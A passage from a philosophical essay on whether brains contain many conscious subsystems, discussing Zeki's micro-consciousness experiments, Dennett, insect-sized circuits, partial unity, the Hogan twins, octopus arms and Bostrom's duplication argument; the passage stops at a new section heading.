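The two-premise argument applies to a small part of the brain only if that part would be conscious on its own. Unlike people who have lost a hemisphere, an isolated patch of visual cortex cannot say that it is conscious. Support for smaller conscious parts therefore has to come partly from experiments in which people seem to become aware of different features of a scene at different times, and partly from comparisons of circuits in the human brain with the brains of insects.

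### Seeing colour before motion

Areas of the visual cortex specialise in different features. V4 deals mainly with colour, and V5 with motion. The neuroscientist Semir Zeki thinks activity in such an area can be enough for an experience of the feature it handles. He calls these local experiences *micro-consciousnesses*.

His best-known evidence is an experiment he published with Konstantinos Moutoussis in 1997. *Visual Asynchrony & Temporally Extended Contents* (Chuard, 2022) describes the design. Squares on a black screen moved up and down together while all switching between red and green at the same time. A full cycle took 565 or 706 milliseconds. In some trials colour and direction changed at the same moment, and in others the colour changed partway through a movement. Participants watched the cycle repeat and said which colour the squares were when they moved in a given direction.

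The squares seemed a single colour throughout a movement only when their direction changed about 80 to 140 milliseconds before their colour did. Participants were therefore pairing each colour with motion shown roughly a tenth of a second earlier. Zeki (2015), in *A massively asynchronous, parallel brain*, estimates that people perceive colour about 80 milliseconds before motion and 40 milliseconds before the orientation of lines.

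The effect appears only when the changes are fairly fast. In a 565-millisecond cycle, each colour lasts about 283 milliseconds. If colour and direction change together but people see the new colour 80 milliseconds sooner, they will see the wrong pairing for 80 of every 283 milliseconds, or about 28 per cent of the time. If each colour lasted a full second, they would see the wrong pairing only 8 per cent of the time and might not notice.

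Participants' answers could reflect how they approached the task, not what they saw. *Asynchrony in Visual Consciousness and the Possible Involvement of Attention* (Moutoussis, 2012) describes a check by Arnold and colleagues that avoided this problem because nobody had to judge which colour went with which direction. After people watch a pattern rotate for a while, a still pattern seems to rotate the other way. If red usually accompanies one direction and green the other, the direction of this illusion comes to depend on the colour of the still pattern. The illusion's strength varied as it would if people perceive motion later than colour, and it was not greatest when colour and direction had changed in step.

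Zeki's reasoning from these results goes roughly like this:

1. Separate areas process colour and motion, and each finishes in its own time.
2. People perceive colour before motion.
3. To perceive a feature is to be conscious of it.

So people become conscious of colour and motion separately, through activity in separate places.

Zeki also cites Riddoch syndrome, in which people blinded by damage to V1 can still consciously see fast movement. Signals about fast movement reach V5 by a route that bypasses V1, so V5 can apparently contribute an experience of motion without V1. Less convincingly, he adds that it would waste resources if the results of an early processing stage only went to the next stage and never reached experience. Intermediate results can be useful without being experienced, just as someone adding up a long bill needs the running totals even though only the final sum appears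 at the bottom.

### From a delay to a separate experience

A delay in processing motion need not be a delay in experiencing it. Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne pointed out that the brain can represent an event at one time as happening at another, much as a postmark shows when a letter was sent even if it arrives late.

Shin'ya Nishida and Alan Johnston used this idea to explain the colour and motion results, proposing that the brain attaches time markers to changes and sometimes matches the wrong ones. The brain can detect a colour change by comparing two moments, but it needs three to detect a reversal of direction, so reversals are harder to mark. *Probing perceptual asynchrony* (2002), a commentary on their work, concludes that researchers must distinguish how the brain codes the timing of events from how it represents the events themselves.

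Some evidence supports their account. When participants say which change came first, instead of pairing colours with directions, the lag almost disappears, falling to about 6 milliseconds according to Chuard. Nishida and Johnston also found that people reacted equally quickly to colours and to directions of motion.

However, the lag shrinks when the two directions are less than 180 degrees apart. Moutoussis points out that neurons preferring opposite directions inhibit each other most, so opposite directions should take longest to process. The time-marker account does not explain why the size of the turn should matter, since every turn is the same kind of change. He also notes that people judge the order of two changes from memory but judge pairings while they watch. The brain therefore probably takes longer to process motion in this task, but it is less certain that experience has the same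 delay. David Eagleman has suggested that the visual system waits about 80 milliseconds for slower information before it produces any experience. Chuard thinks the little available evidence counts against this.

Even if people experience colour before motion, it doesn't follow that one subject sees the colour and another sees the motion, since a single person can see lightning before hearing thunder. By Gottlieb and Fischer's rule, there are two subjects only if two experiences happen at the same time and there is nothing it is like to have them together. Participants in the 1997 experiment reported seeing a colour and a direction together, even though they often got the pairing wrong. Chuard notes that the brain could combine a new colour with slightly older motion before either reached consciousness, in which case the person would have one experience with mistaken contents.

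Moutoussis recognises that participants must somehow combine colour and motion to do the task. He and Zeki have proposed what he calls a "bold, perhaps extreme solution", in which the two experiences are joined only by occurring at the same time. But simultaneity cannot be enough, because if one person tastes coffee at the moment another hears a bell, nobody experiences both.

The delays also do not correspond to separate brain areas. In *Perceptual asynchrony for motion*, Lo and Zeki (2014) found that people perceive two kinds of motion at different times even though the same visual areas process both. If every such delay marked a separate consciousness, a single area could contain several. Some theorists welcome this conclusion. *Quantized visual awareness* argues for units of visual awareness and compares them to Zeki's micro-consciousnesses, and Zeki thinks that awareness of motion may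 depend on only some of the cells in V5. But then a difference in timing is very weak evidence of how many subjects there are.

Some visual features may be unable to produce an experience on their own. *Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis of object perception* argues that people can be conscious of a diffuse colour without any form, but not of a form without surface properties such as colour. Even when people see a shape in the wrong colour, their visual system has filled it with some colour.

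Zeki's evidence is weakest on what an area would do in isolation. People with Riddoch syndrome have lost V1 but keep much of the rest of their cortex, including whatever they use to report what they see. Zeki himself thinks an area cut off from every other cortical area probably couldn't finish processing its signals. V5 can also be active without the person perceiving any motion. His examples of local experience are mostly things people can report, so they may be components of the person's experience rather than the experiences of conscious subsystems.

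### Dennett's multiple drafts

Zeki assumes that each local process becomes conscious at a definite time. Dennett denies this in his *multiple drafts* theory, which holds that processes throughout the brain continually produce interpretations of what is happening, and that these compete for influence. He compares consciousness to fame. An interpretation becomes conscious by having a lasting effect on other processes, and it doesn't have to reach a special place in the brain first.

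Mandik (2010), in *multiple-drafts theory of consciousness*, describes one of Dennett's examples, in which a red circle flashes and disappears, then a green circle flashes nearby. People say they saw a single circle move across and change colour on the way. The brain may have delayed their experience until the green circle had appeared, so that they experienced a moving circle, or they may have experienced two still circles and immediately misremembered them. Dennett thinks there is no basis for choosing between these explanations. He concludes that there is no fact about consciousness beyond how things seem to the person, and that how things seem depends on the belief the person ends up with.

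If V4 registers red 80 milliseconds before V5 registers upward motion, then on Dennett's view there is no further fact about whether V4 was conscious of red in the meantime. He holds that the red is conscious because of its later effects on things such as memory and speech, so a colour signal that affected nothing else would not be conscious.

Critics accuse Dennett of *verificationism*, the view that a claim has no truth value, or no meaning, if nobody could check it. This matters here because nobody can check for a conscious subsystem by asking the person. If we reject verificationism, a local process might have felt like something even though it left no trace. Schwitzgebel makes a different objection in *dennett on cartesian theater* (2007). He thinks Dennett mainly shows that experiences may have no exact timing within a few tenths of a second, then concludes that there are generally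 no definite facts about the flow of experience. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. A party may have no exact starting second, but there is still a fact about whether it took place.

Dennett's theory counts against a conscious V4 or V5, but it doesn't obviously exclude every conscious part. If the components of a circuit competed for lasting influence over what the circuit itself did, the winners might have a small-scale version of fame, much as a person can be famous in only one town. The circuit would need a fairly rich organisation of its own, however, and insects show how small a system with such an organisation might be.

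### Circuits the size of an insect's brain

Some adult insects have fewer than 10,000 neurons, and there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence that insects are conscious. The researcher Carl Shulman uses this to argue for premise 1, according to Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, a 2022 report for Rethink Priorities. His argument goes roughly like this:

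1. Insects might be conscious.
2. Human brains contain many parts that are at least as complex as an insect's brain and have greater capabilities.
3. If an insect might be conscious, so might an isolated part of a brain that is at least as complex and capable.

So some parts of a human brain might be conscious if they worked in isolation.

Size alone is a bad reason to deny that small circuits could be conscious. Anyone who thinks that a fruit fly, with about 200,000 neurons, could be conscious cannot say that 200,000 human neurons are too few for consciousness.

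Step 3 is much less secure, because "complex" and "capable" can describe very different kinds of system. The chip that draws the scenery in a computer game may do far more calculation than the program that controls a character, but only the program determines where the character goes. Similarly, a circuit in the human visual cortex might distinguish edges more finely than a fly can, without doing most of the other things a fly's brain does.

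Fischer and colleagues note that Shulman and Tomasik can be read as making a claim about how much experience a brain has, rather than about separate subjects within it. On this reading, each edge or colour that a brain detects adds a little to the total, as each pixel adds to a picture. A human brain could then contain far more experience than a fly's, even if all of it belonged to one subject.

### Broadcasting within a part

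Michael St. Jules argued in 2020 that several leading theories of consciousness, taken literally, apply to very simple systems. He thinks theories that avoid this result often do so through an assumption that seems arbitrary and has no other purpose. Shulman similarly suggests that tiny computer programs could meet the minimal requirements of the available theories.

St. Jules's main example is the broadcasting that global workspace theory identifies with consciousness. In a visual area made up of ten small circuits, one circuit might detect an edge and send the result to the other nine. This broadcast is local to one part of the brain, but it reaches every circuit in the area. St. Jules asks why reaching every system in part of a brain would not be enough for experience if reaching every system in a whole brain is.

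Whether this argument works depends on what "global" means. If it means "to everything in the system", the argument is hard to reject, because we can treat any part of a brain as a system. If it means "to at least a certain number of systems", the choice of number would need a justification, and nobody has given one.

A better definition specifies what the receiving systems do. Dehaene's workspace connects perception with memory, evaluation, attention and movement. An edge detector that sends its results to nine similar circuits reaches none of these other systems, so it isn't a small version of the workspace. Baars also includes selective attention in the theory, which frontal areas direct and pain or emotion can interrupt. The edge detector doesn't select anything if it passes on every edge it detects.

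This definition of "global" is principled but imprecise. People with severe amnesia or complete paralysis can be conscious, so a workspace can apparently lose some of its usual connections, but workspace theorists still need to say which ones. The definition also makes the number of neurons less important. A fly's brain might have a workspace because it connects perception to memory, evaluation and movement, while a larger piece of human visual cortex might not.

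Recurrent processing theory faces a similar challenge. Tomasik and St. Jules point out that an electron influences other particles, which then influence the electron. This is a loop if described abstractly enough, and according to the theory, certain loops are conscious. Fischer and colleagues answer that many of the theory's supporters only mean that a particular kind of loop accompanies reported experience in humans, which implies nothing about electrons. Supporters who think that experience consists in recurrent processing cannot give this answer, so they have to say which loops count and why. Loops in a small patch of cortex might still count on their account, so St. Jules's challenge is more serious for this theory than for a workspace theory that specifies the receiving systems.

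### What functionalism requires

St. Jules also co-wrote the 2022 report, which argues that conscious subsystems are very unlikely. One of its main objections is that functionalism gives little support to arguments from neuron counts, because standard versions of the view focus on how a state relates to sensory input, behaviour and other mental states.

Fischer and colleagues add an argument from evolution. Natural selection shaped the fly's brain to keep a fly alive and help it reproduce, whereas it shaped each part of a human brain to contribute to what the whole person does. It would therefore be a remarkable coincidence if a human circuit had evolved the same pattern of activity as a fly's brain. The layout of the human brain and the distances signals have to travel make such a match even less likely.

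This is a good reply to anyone who infers that a human circuit is conscious because it is about the size of a fly's brain. It does not show that the circuit is unconscious, because something can be conscious without being organised exactly like a fly. Birds and octopuses have very different brains, and both may have experiences. The circuit would only need to resemble conscious animals in the respects that matter for consciousness, and nobody is sure what those are. Fischer and colleagues allow for this when they ask for evidence that the functions are identical "or at least similar enough".

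They also suggest functions that might matter, including selective attention, a model of one's own attention, control over planning and impulses, and flexible approach and avoidance. Some of these probably require a system to bring together information from many sources and choose among it. A brain may have only a few such bottlenecks, in which case it is unlikely to contain thousands of separate copies of these functions, let alone thousands of circuits in which all of them work together.

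The argument is more persuasive for *valence*, the quality of feeling good or bad, than for experience in general. The pain of rejection, for instance, seems to require understanding a social situation, which a small circuit presumably cannot do. Fischer and colleagues cite evidence that physical pain depends on some of the same brain regions as social pain, so physical pain might need similarly complex representations. But a shared region could do different things in the two cases. Even if valence needs a brain-wide bottleneck, a circuit could have a faint experience of colour that felt neither good nor bad.

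A human brain has far more neurons than a fly's. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the extra neurons allow finer perception, more categories, more kinds of input and wider broadcasting, rather than repeating the functions that make a fly conscious. This is a plausible alternative to thousands of small minds, much as a company that grows from ten employees to ten thousand usually gets larger departments instead of splitting into a thousand companies.

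This matters less to someone who isn't a functionalist. A panpsychist, who thinks that experience is present throughout nature, need not expect a conscious circuit to evaluate or choose anything. But for a panpsychist, the comparison with insects would add little to the case for conscious circuits, because they would already attribute experience to much simpler things.

### Evidence about a circuit's organisation

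To find out whether a circuit has the organisation functionalists require, researchers would first need to know how the relevant functions work together in an animal they believe is conscious. In a fly, they might trace how a smell competes with other signals, how the fly compares it with past smells, and how it comes to treat the smell as a sign of food or danger. Maps of the fly's wiring would help, but researchers would have to combine them with recordings of neural activity.

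Researchers could then look for a similar arrangement within a human circuit. Finding only one of the functions would not be enough. For example, V5 has a simple form of competition, because its neurons suppress the responses of neurons that respond most to motion in the opposite direction. But that is much simpler than treating a movement as dangerous and choosing how to respond to it.

They would also need to show that the circuit performed these functions itself. An experiment might silence the rest of the brain while still supplying the circuit with its normal inputs. If the circuit could still learn what was good or bad for some goal and change its output accordingly, that would be striking evidence that it did the evaluation itself. If it stopped evaluating anything, the evaluation probably depended on the larger system. The experimenters would also have to replace the signals from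 the brainstem and thalamus, or the circuit might fall into slow waves, as the disconnected cortex of hemispherotomy patients does. The possibility of slow waves is also a reason to doubt premise 1 for any patch of cortex that is physically cut off from the rest of the brain.

Fischer and colleagues imagine a technology that would let subsystems report their own conscious states. Some people think meditation, or therapy that treats a mind as a family of parts, already makes this possible. But any such report still depends on the person's attention and speech, so these practices might create new experiences in the person instead of revealing hidden ones.

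An engineer could connect V4 directly to a loudspeaker so that its activity played a recording of the words "I see red", but this would be weak evidence of experience because a simple light sensor could play the same recording. The words would be better evidence if the circuit kept track of its own states and used that information to choose what to report.

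## Overlapping minds and counts that are not whole numbers

People who argue about how many subjects a brain contains usually assume that each experience belongs to just one subject. They also tend to assume that the answer is a definite whole number, even if nobody can find out which. Some philosophers reject one or both of these assumptions.

### One experience with two owners

The philosopher Luke Roelofs rejects the first. In the 2019 book *Combining Minds*, Roelofs argues that smaller conscious subjects can make up a larger one, whose experiences may be nothing more than a combination of theirs. In a review also titled *Combining Minds*, Schwitzgebel (2021) explains that Roelofs compares consciousness to mass. A person might weigh 70 kilograms and their brain 1.5, but adding the two figures would count the brain's mass twice. Similarly, if part of a brain is in pain, the whole can have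 that same pain, in which case there are two subjects but only one pain.

This would make the billions of overlapping subjects in Unger's problem of the many less extravagant, because they could all share one experience of tasting chocolate instead of each having a separate one.

The usual objection is that experiences are private. *Against Phenomenal Bonding* allows that two subjects might have exactly similar experiences, but rejects as unintelligible the idea that they could have the very same one. *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects* (Roelofs 2016) replies that this principle has a strong and a weak version. The strong version rules out any two subjects sharing an experience, while the weak version rules it out only for subjects with no parts in common, such as two ordinary people. Roelofs thinks the weak version captures everything that makes privacy plausible,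 and it allows a hemisphere to share an experience with the person it belongs to. Other properties can be shared by a part and a whole in the same way. Scratching the roof of a car, for example, makes one scratch that belongs to both the roof and the car.

The comparison with a scratch is less helpful than it looks. *Putting our minds together*, a conference abstract, objects that a whole may be "partly" something only in the sense that one of its parts is. A car is scratched when one of its parts is, but a room isn't in pain when someone inside it is. Roelofs accepts even this kind of case, preferring a form of panpsychism on which every collection of things is a subject, although most such subjects are too disorganised to reflect on anything. Roelofs also offers a version for people who reject panpsychism, on which a whole has its parts' experiences only if the parts work together in the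 right way. That version can exclude the room, but the comparison with a scratch doesn't support the extra condition, because a car with a scratched part is scratched however its parts work together.

Another objection is that experiences affect one another. Suppose that a bad mood makes coffee taste worse, and that a hemisphere shares the taste with the person but not the mood. It seems the coffee would then taste one way to the person and another to the hemisphere, which is impossible if they share a single experience. Roelofs answers that the taste depends on what it is unified with, not on what else its owner feels. The hemisphere would taste the coffee as the mood had altered it, without feeling the mood. Roelofs compares this to seeing a coffee cup. We see only the front, but we see it as the front of something that has a back.

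This answer is consistent, but it conflicts with Gottlieb and Fischer's rule that unified experiences belong to the same subject. In the example, the taste and the mood are unified and the person has both, but the hemisphere has only the taste. So finding that two experiences are unified would not show that every subject who has one also has the other.

### Three experiences and two links

In a simple case of partial unity, experiences A and B are felt together, and so are B and C, but A and C are not.

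A split-brain patient might have overlapping minds. Suppose the patient sees "hot" on the left (A) and "dog" on the right (C) while feeling anxious (B). There might be an experience of seeing "hot" while anxious, and an experience of seeing "dog" with that same anxiety, but no experience of seeing both words together. Cochrane (2020) points out in *A case of shared consciousness* that this view could explain why these patients have trouble comparing objects even though their emotions seem undivided. It would also allow experience to become less unified as the brain becomes less connected.

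Few philosophers have accepted the idea. Michael Lockwood defended it in 1989 but had doubts by 1994. Elizabeth Schechter offered a preliminary defence in 2014 but didn't adopt it in her 2018 book. Schwitzgebel and Nelson list Susan Hurley, Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne among its critics.

One difficulty is that a picture with four dots would fit the same behaviour. The patient might have two similar anxieties, one felt with "hot" and the other with "dog", and therefore two separate streams of experience. Cochrane thinks the two pictures differ in principle, because if there is only one anxiety, changing how it feels on one side must also change how it feels on the other. To test this, researchers would have to alter the feeling itself and nothing around it, which they can't yet do.

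Critics also complain that nobody can imagine partial unity from within. We can imagine seeing "hot" while anxious, and then seeing "dog" while anxious, but if we imagine all three experiences at once, we imagine them as unified. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the critics are asking for a contradiction, a single unified act of imagination containing experiences that are not unified. No single point of view includes all three experiences, so there is none to imagine. According to Cochrane, Schechter has pointed out that we can't imagine having two separate streams of consciousness either. These are good replies to the complaint, but they give us no reason to think that anyone's experience is partially unified.

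In *The Disunity of Consciousness in Everyday Experience*, Schwitzgebel (2024) suggests that ordinary experience may often be disunified. An absent-minded driver sees the road, feels the wheel and thinks about philosophy, and these processes have little influence on one another. If the driver stops to check, the experiences seem to be felt together, but checking may be what joins them, which is the refrigerator-light problem again. Schwitzgebel had thought of the argument only a week earlier, and his introspective evidence is a few attempts to catch himself off guard.

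If the driver's experiences are disunified, the counting rule implies that there are at least two subjects in the car, and that at least one of them disappears when he starts paying attention. It seems more reasonable to give up the rule than to accept this.

### The case for unclear numbers

Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that the number of subjects need not be a definite whole number. They define a subject as just a bundle of unified experiences, partly because this makes their thesis harder to defend. Conjoined twins can share much of a body, and a personality can change gradually. Unclear cases would therefore be easy to find if a subject were a body or a personality, but it is much less obvious that experiences could fail to form definite bundles.

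The argument begins with what consciousness depends on according to the main theories. In one example, a brain has seven systems that can receive information, three in one cluster and four in another. Some information reaches all seven, some reaches only one cluster, and some reaches just one system in each. Global workspace theory doesn't settle whether this is one workspace with gaps or two that overlap. On a higher-order theory, two monitoring systems that are only partly integrated might represent some of the same visual states. On Dennett's view, an interpretation could have wide influence among the processes that control speech but none among those that control the left hand. Integrated information theory is an exception, because its mathematics always produces a whole number of minds.

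Supporters of the other theories could add a rule that does the same, but they would have to justify where it draws the line. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think any such line will look arbitrary, and they use a gradual series to show why. A fertilised egg has no brain, and a newborn child does. If we examine every stage in between, as finely as we like, there are four options:

1. The developing system is a conscious subject from the beginning.
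2. It is never a conscious subject.
3. It becomes one suddenly, at an exact moment.
4. It becomes one without any such sharp change.

Panpsychists like Roelofs can choose the first option, and people who deny that conscious subjects exist can choose the second. Everyone else has to choose between the third and the fourth. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find a sudden change hard to believe, since the physical difference between one stage and the next can be as small as we like. Even water, which seems to freeze at an exact temperature, passes through intermediate states.

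The same options arise if surgeons join two brains, one nerve connection at a time, until they work as a single brain. Roelofs again chooses the first, on which every collection of parts was a subject all along, so the joining changes only the degree of integration and not the number of subjects.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson distinguish two ways a count can fail to be a definite whole number. An *intermediate* number is a definite amount between whole numbers. If a workspace of size 1,000 supported exactly zero subjects and one of size 2,000 exactly one, a workspace of size 1,500 might support exactly half a subject, as a glass can be half full. The number is *indeterminate* if there is no fact about which number is correct, as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

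They claim only that counts of at least one of these kinds are possible. Many philosophers find intermediate numbers harder to accept, and it is not obvious what would make something 0.8 of a subject rather than 0.7. (Nick Bostrom's proposal that a brain can produce a fractional quantity of experience is related, but it concerns amounts of experience.)

Sometimes no single number would be useful. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine a computer in orbit that controls 200 robots, each with its own processor. The whole system might be one subject if it has enough connections of the right kind, or 201 if it has very few. Saying that a system in between contains 101 subjects would wrongly suggest something like a crowd of 101 ordinary people. A map of which parts are integrated, and how closely, would be more informative.

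They also use partial unity to argue for the same conclusion. Suppose two aliens each have a million experiences of their own but share a bit of brain tissue, and with it the faint sound of a distant motor. They are plausibly two subjects. Now suppose they share a million experiences and differ only in that one field of experience includes a green dot and the other a red dot. This looks more like one subject with a tiny split. If the first case gradually turned into the second, neither "one" nor "two" would seem like the right number of subjects in the middle.

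One could answer that there are two overlapping fields of experience throughout, just as {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} are exactly two sets. Schwitzgebel and Nelson accept that we might be able to count fields this way, but they think calling them two subjects would be a mistake when the fields differ only by a dot. They may be right, but then what is unclear is how to use the word "subject", not what anyone feels. The more radical part of their thesis requires cases in which it is unclear whether an experience occurs at all, or whether two experiences are felt together.

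### Whether feeling can be a borderline matter

Many people find such cases impossible. Schwitzgebel and Nelson illustrate the worry with Marcel, who is sipping tea with cake crumbs in it and remembering his past. If we take away the taste, he is still fully a subject, though he has fewer experiences. If we then fade the memory until only the dim glow of a night-light is left, he is still experiencing something. Once the glow is gone too, he experiences nothing. Even the faintest experience is still an experience, so it seems there cannot be half a subject.

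Michael Antony, Philip Goff and Jonathan Simon have all argued against borderline consciousness. An opponent could strengthen the worry about Marcel like this:

1. When it is unclear whether some sand is a heap, the only thing left unsettled is how to apply the word "heap". Someone who knew the position of every grain would be missing no further fact.
2. Whether an animal is in pain is never just a question of how to apply a word, because it makes a difference to the animal.

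So it cannot be unclear, in the way it is unclear whether some sand is a heap, whether an animal is in pain.

Similar reasoning applies to unity. On Bayne and Chalmers's account, if it were unclear whether two experiences were unified, it would be unclear whether there was a larger experience that included both. Dainton instead treats unity as a basic relation that we cannot analyse further. Opponents of vague unity can then argue that unity can't be vague because nothing is vague at the most basic level of reality. Schwitzgebel and Nelson note that Dennett would have denied that unity is basic.

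Schwitzgebel and Nelson give the same reply to the worry about Marcel as they do about partial unity. When we try to imagine a borderline experience, we imagine a definite but faint one instead. Being in a borderline state does not feel any definite way, and our failure to imagine such a state is not evidence against it. Creatures who often passed through such states might even have a word for them, and Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest "mizzy".

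This reply works against the argument from imagination but not against the argument about heaps. Answering that argument requires saying that pain is like a heap after all, so that someone who knew everything about how the animal's brain was working would be missing no further fact about whether it was in pain. A functionalist might say this. Anyone who thinks that how a pain feels is a further fact will disagree, but they then have to accept that consciousness begins at an exact moment in every gradual series, even if nobody could ever find that moment. Schwitzgebel and Nelson call this a bold claim to make about every possible case. But if the argument about heaps is sound, it applies to every case, so the boldness of the claim isn't a separate reason to reject it.

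### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in 2006, are *craniopagus* twins, meaning they are conjoined at the head. A thin band of neural tissue connects their thalami, structures deep in the brain that pass on signals from every sense except smell.

When Cochrane wrote about the twins in 2020, scientists had published no thorough first-hand report on them. The physical connection is undisputed, but most of what philosophers say about its effects comes from television documentaries and newspaper articles. The documentaries contain useful footage, but their makers had an incentive to choose striking incidents.

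| Claim about the twins | What it is based on |
|---|---|
| With her own eyes covered, Tatiana can report what Krista's eyes see | Informal observations in documentaries and the press |
| Each twin can move some of the other's limbs | A documentary's account of brain scans, with some supporting footage |
| They can feel a headache together | Footage of them crying out at the same moment, and Tatiana's statement that both get it |
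| Their emotions match | Their mother's description |
| They talk to each other silently | Their own statement, without scientific confirmation |
| Krista tries to stop Tatiana eating ketchup because she dislikes it | An often-repeated anecdote |

Some of these claims would be easy to test. Cochrane suggests asking the twins to agree silently on a number between one and a thousand and then say it aloud at the same time. Two people choosing at random would match about once in a thousand attempts.

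It is much harder to find out whether the twins share experiences. Cochrane considers three possibilities. They might share one unified set of experiences, but this is unlikely because they have different preferences and each seems able to move limbs that the other can't. They might have mostly separate experiences but share some, so that when someone strokes Krista's cheek, there is a single sensation that both of them have. Or they might have entirely separate experiences that resemble each other because the same signals reach both brains.

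If Krista and Tatiana share some experiences, they fit the picture with three dots. Krista might feel the touch on her cheek (B) together with control over her left arm (A), while Tatiana feels the same touch together with control over her own right arm (C). Neither would feel A and C together. The main difference from the split-brain example is that the three experiences would be spread across two people.

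Very similar reports from the twins could come from one shared experience or from two closely matching ones, so they don't show which the twins have. Differences between their reports don't show this either. After a sledging accident in which Tatiana landed on her buttock, Krista said she had felt it but it hadn't hurt her. They could have shared a sensation that only Tatiana's brain made unpleasant, or had two different sensations.

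Cochrane thinks some sharing is likely, for a reason that doesn't depend on the twins' reports:

1. There is no single place in the brain where everything becomes conscious. Instead, each aspect of an experience is located where the brain processes that aspect.
2. When Krista injures her arm, her own nervous system does some of the processing of the pain, up to and including her thalamus, before the signal reaches Tatiana.
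3. Both twins feel the pain, and both rely on that processing.

So some of the pain is a single experience that belongs to both twins.

The second half of step 1 is the weak point. According to several theories, feeling anything requires activity across much more of the brain, and the twins don't share all of that activity. Cochrane answers that such activity could make the pain conscious where the brain first processed it, without copying it elsewhere. Copying would be wasteful, and evolution tends to reuse what already exists.

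But one source can produce two experiences without the brain making a full copy of it, just as one microphone can produce two sounds by feeding two loudspeakers. If each twin's cortex has to respond before she feels anything, one signal from Krista's thalamus could produce two pains. Sharing is a reasonable interpretation of the case, but the argument for it depends on a disputed view about where experiences are located.

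### The octopus

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, 350 million of them in its arms. The brain sends an arm a general command, and the arm's nerves control most of the details using information from the arm's sensors. For example, these nerves store the movement pattern for fetching an object, in which the arm bends as if it had an elbow. The philosopher Sidney Carls-Diamante has argued that each arm is a cognitive system in its own right. If each arm were also conscious, an octopus might contain nine subjects, one for each of its eight arms and one for its brain.

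Gottlieb and Fischer consider two strategies for showing that an animal contains several subjects. The *duplication strategy* works like this:

1. Find parts of the animal that are intrinsic duplicates of things we already know to be conscious.
2. Show that the experiences these parts support cannot be reported or used together.
3. Infer that the experiences are not unified, and so belong to different subjects.

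This fits split-brain patients well. They follow an argument by Schechter, who considers the whole patient except for one hemisphere. That part closely matches someone who has lost the hemisphere, and such people are conscious. The last step of the argument is controversial because it treats divided access as proof of divided experience. Elsewhere, Gottlieb gives a probability of at most 10 per cent that split-brain patients contain more than one subject.

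The strategy fails at step 1 for the octopus, because an octopus arm isn't an intrinsic duplicate of anything we know to be conscious. So nothing we have learned from people who lost a hemisphere applies to the arm.

The *mind-first strategy* starts by counting minds, and only then asks whether they are conscious:

1. Decide what counts as a mental state and what makes two mental states part of the same mind.
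2. Use this to count the minds in the animal.
3. Find out whether each mind has conscious states.

We can at least apply this to an octopus, but it requires a theory of what a mind is and a way to tell conscious states from unconscious ones. Carls-Diamante relies partly on the fact that amputated arms can still coordinate their movements. Gottlieb and Fischer object that this is weak evidence about an intact octopus. An arm might become an independent system only after amputation, much as a split-brain patient might gain a second mind only through surgery.

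Gutnick and colleagues showed that an octopus can use what it sees to guide a single arm through a maze, which also counts against the idea that octopus arms act independently. Since only the central brain has access to the visual information, it must be influencing the arm's movements as they happen. On Schechter's view, states of two different minds can affect each other only indirectly, so the brain and arm look more like one mind than two.

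Even if the arms did have minds, those minds might be unconscious. Gottlieb and Fischer find no evidence that an individual arm has a global workspace or represents its own states. Octopuses seem able to learn a rule and then quickly learn its opposite, which some researchers treat as a sign of consciousness, but nobody has shown that an arm can do this by itself. Integrated information theory doesn't clearly support the idea that the arms are conscious either, because in an intact octopus they might lie outside the system with the most integrated information.

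In a 2021 study by Robyn Crook, octopuses groomed the spot where she had injected acid, and stopped when she numbed it. They also preferred the chamber where they had received the anaesthetic to the one where they had been injected with acid. Crook argues that the brain, not the arm, processes information about the injury. If so, an octopus may feel pain *in* an arm without the arm itself feeling anything.

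Gottlieb and Fischer conclude that the duplication strategy cannot show that an octopus contains several subjects, and that the mind-first strategy could do so but has not. Gottlieb gives only a slightly higher probability, 3.5 per cent instead of 2.5, to an octopus containing several subjects in rare circumstances, such as after all its arms have been amputated.

These estimates concern whole numbers of subjects, but an octopus might not have a whole number. A ring of nerve tissue links the eight arms, and Gottlieb and Fischer note that it might unify the arms' experiences, if the arms have any. The arms could then form one subject, or remain eight subjects whose experiences are unified with one another, as Roelofs's view allows. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has suggested that an octopus might have one subject while its brain controls the arms and two when the arms act on their own.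 According to Gottlieb, Godfrey-Smith thinks that even then both subjects might share a single pain. That would be partial unity, but Godfrey-Smith thinks an octopus is unlikely to contain more than one subject.

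## How much experience a duplicated brain produces

People who agree on how many subjects a brain contains can still disagree about how much experience it produces. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) imagines two brains in exactly the same physical state, each of which would produce a certain headache on its own. According to *Duplication*, there are two headaches that feel exactly alike, while according to *Unification*, there is only one, and the second brain is a redundant basis for it.

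Neither thesis is about personal identity, since one person might have both headaches, or two people might share a single headache. The theses also apply to parts of a brain. If two parts, such as the hemispheres, ever had exactly the same experience, a defender of Unification would count it once.

### The case for Duplication

A physicalist might say that the theses differ only in wording, because we have already described everything the two brains do. Bostrom answers that the theses have different implications for ethics and for what counts as evidence.

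Copying a brain that is in severe pain creates a second severe pain if Duplication is true, but no additional pain if Unification is true. Under Unification, then, anyone who cares only about how much pain there is has no reason to object to the copying. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing someone could be less wrong because a matching brain exists somewhere else.

The universe may also be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere through random physical processes. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause pain, since every possible pain exists anyway. Duplication has a milder problem. Adding one pain to infinitely many does not increase the total, but a torturer still creates a pain that would not otherwise have existed.

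Bostrom's argument about evidence uses the radiation left over from the early universe, which is about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will misread its temperature as 3.1. If Duplication is true and the temperature really is 2.7, experiences of reading 2.7 are far more common than experiences of reading 3.1, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence. If Unification is true, each exact experience exists only once, however many brains have it. There are presumably as many possible experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7, so the two kinds of experience would be equally common whatever the temperature was, and a reading would be no evidence of the temperature.

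Bostrom adds that Unification makes your experience depend on what happens in distant galaxies. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that has never occurred anywhere else, and stop two minutes later. This argument is less persuasive, because a defender of Unification can say that all the matching brains produce the one experience together, so your brain never stops contributing.

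### Zuboff's reply

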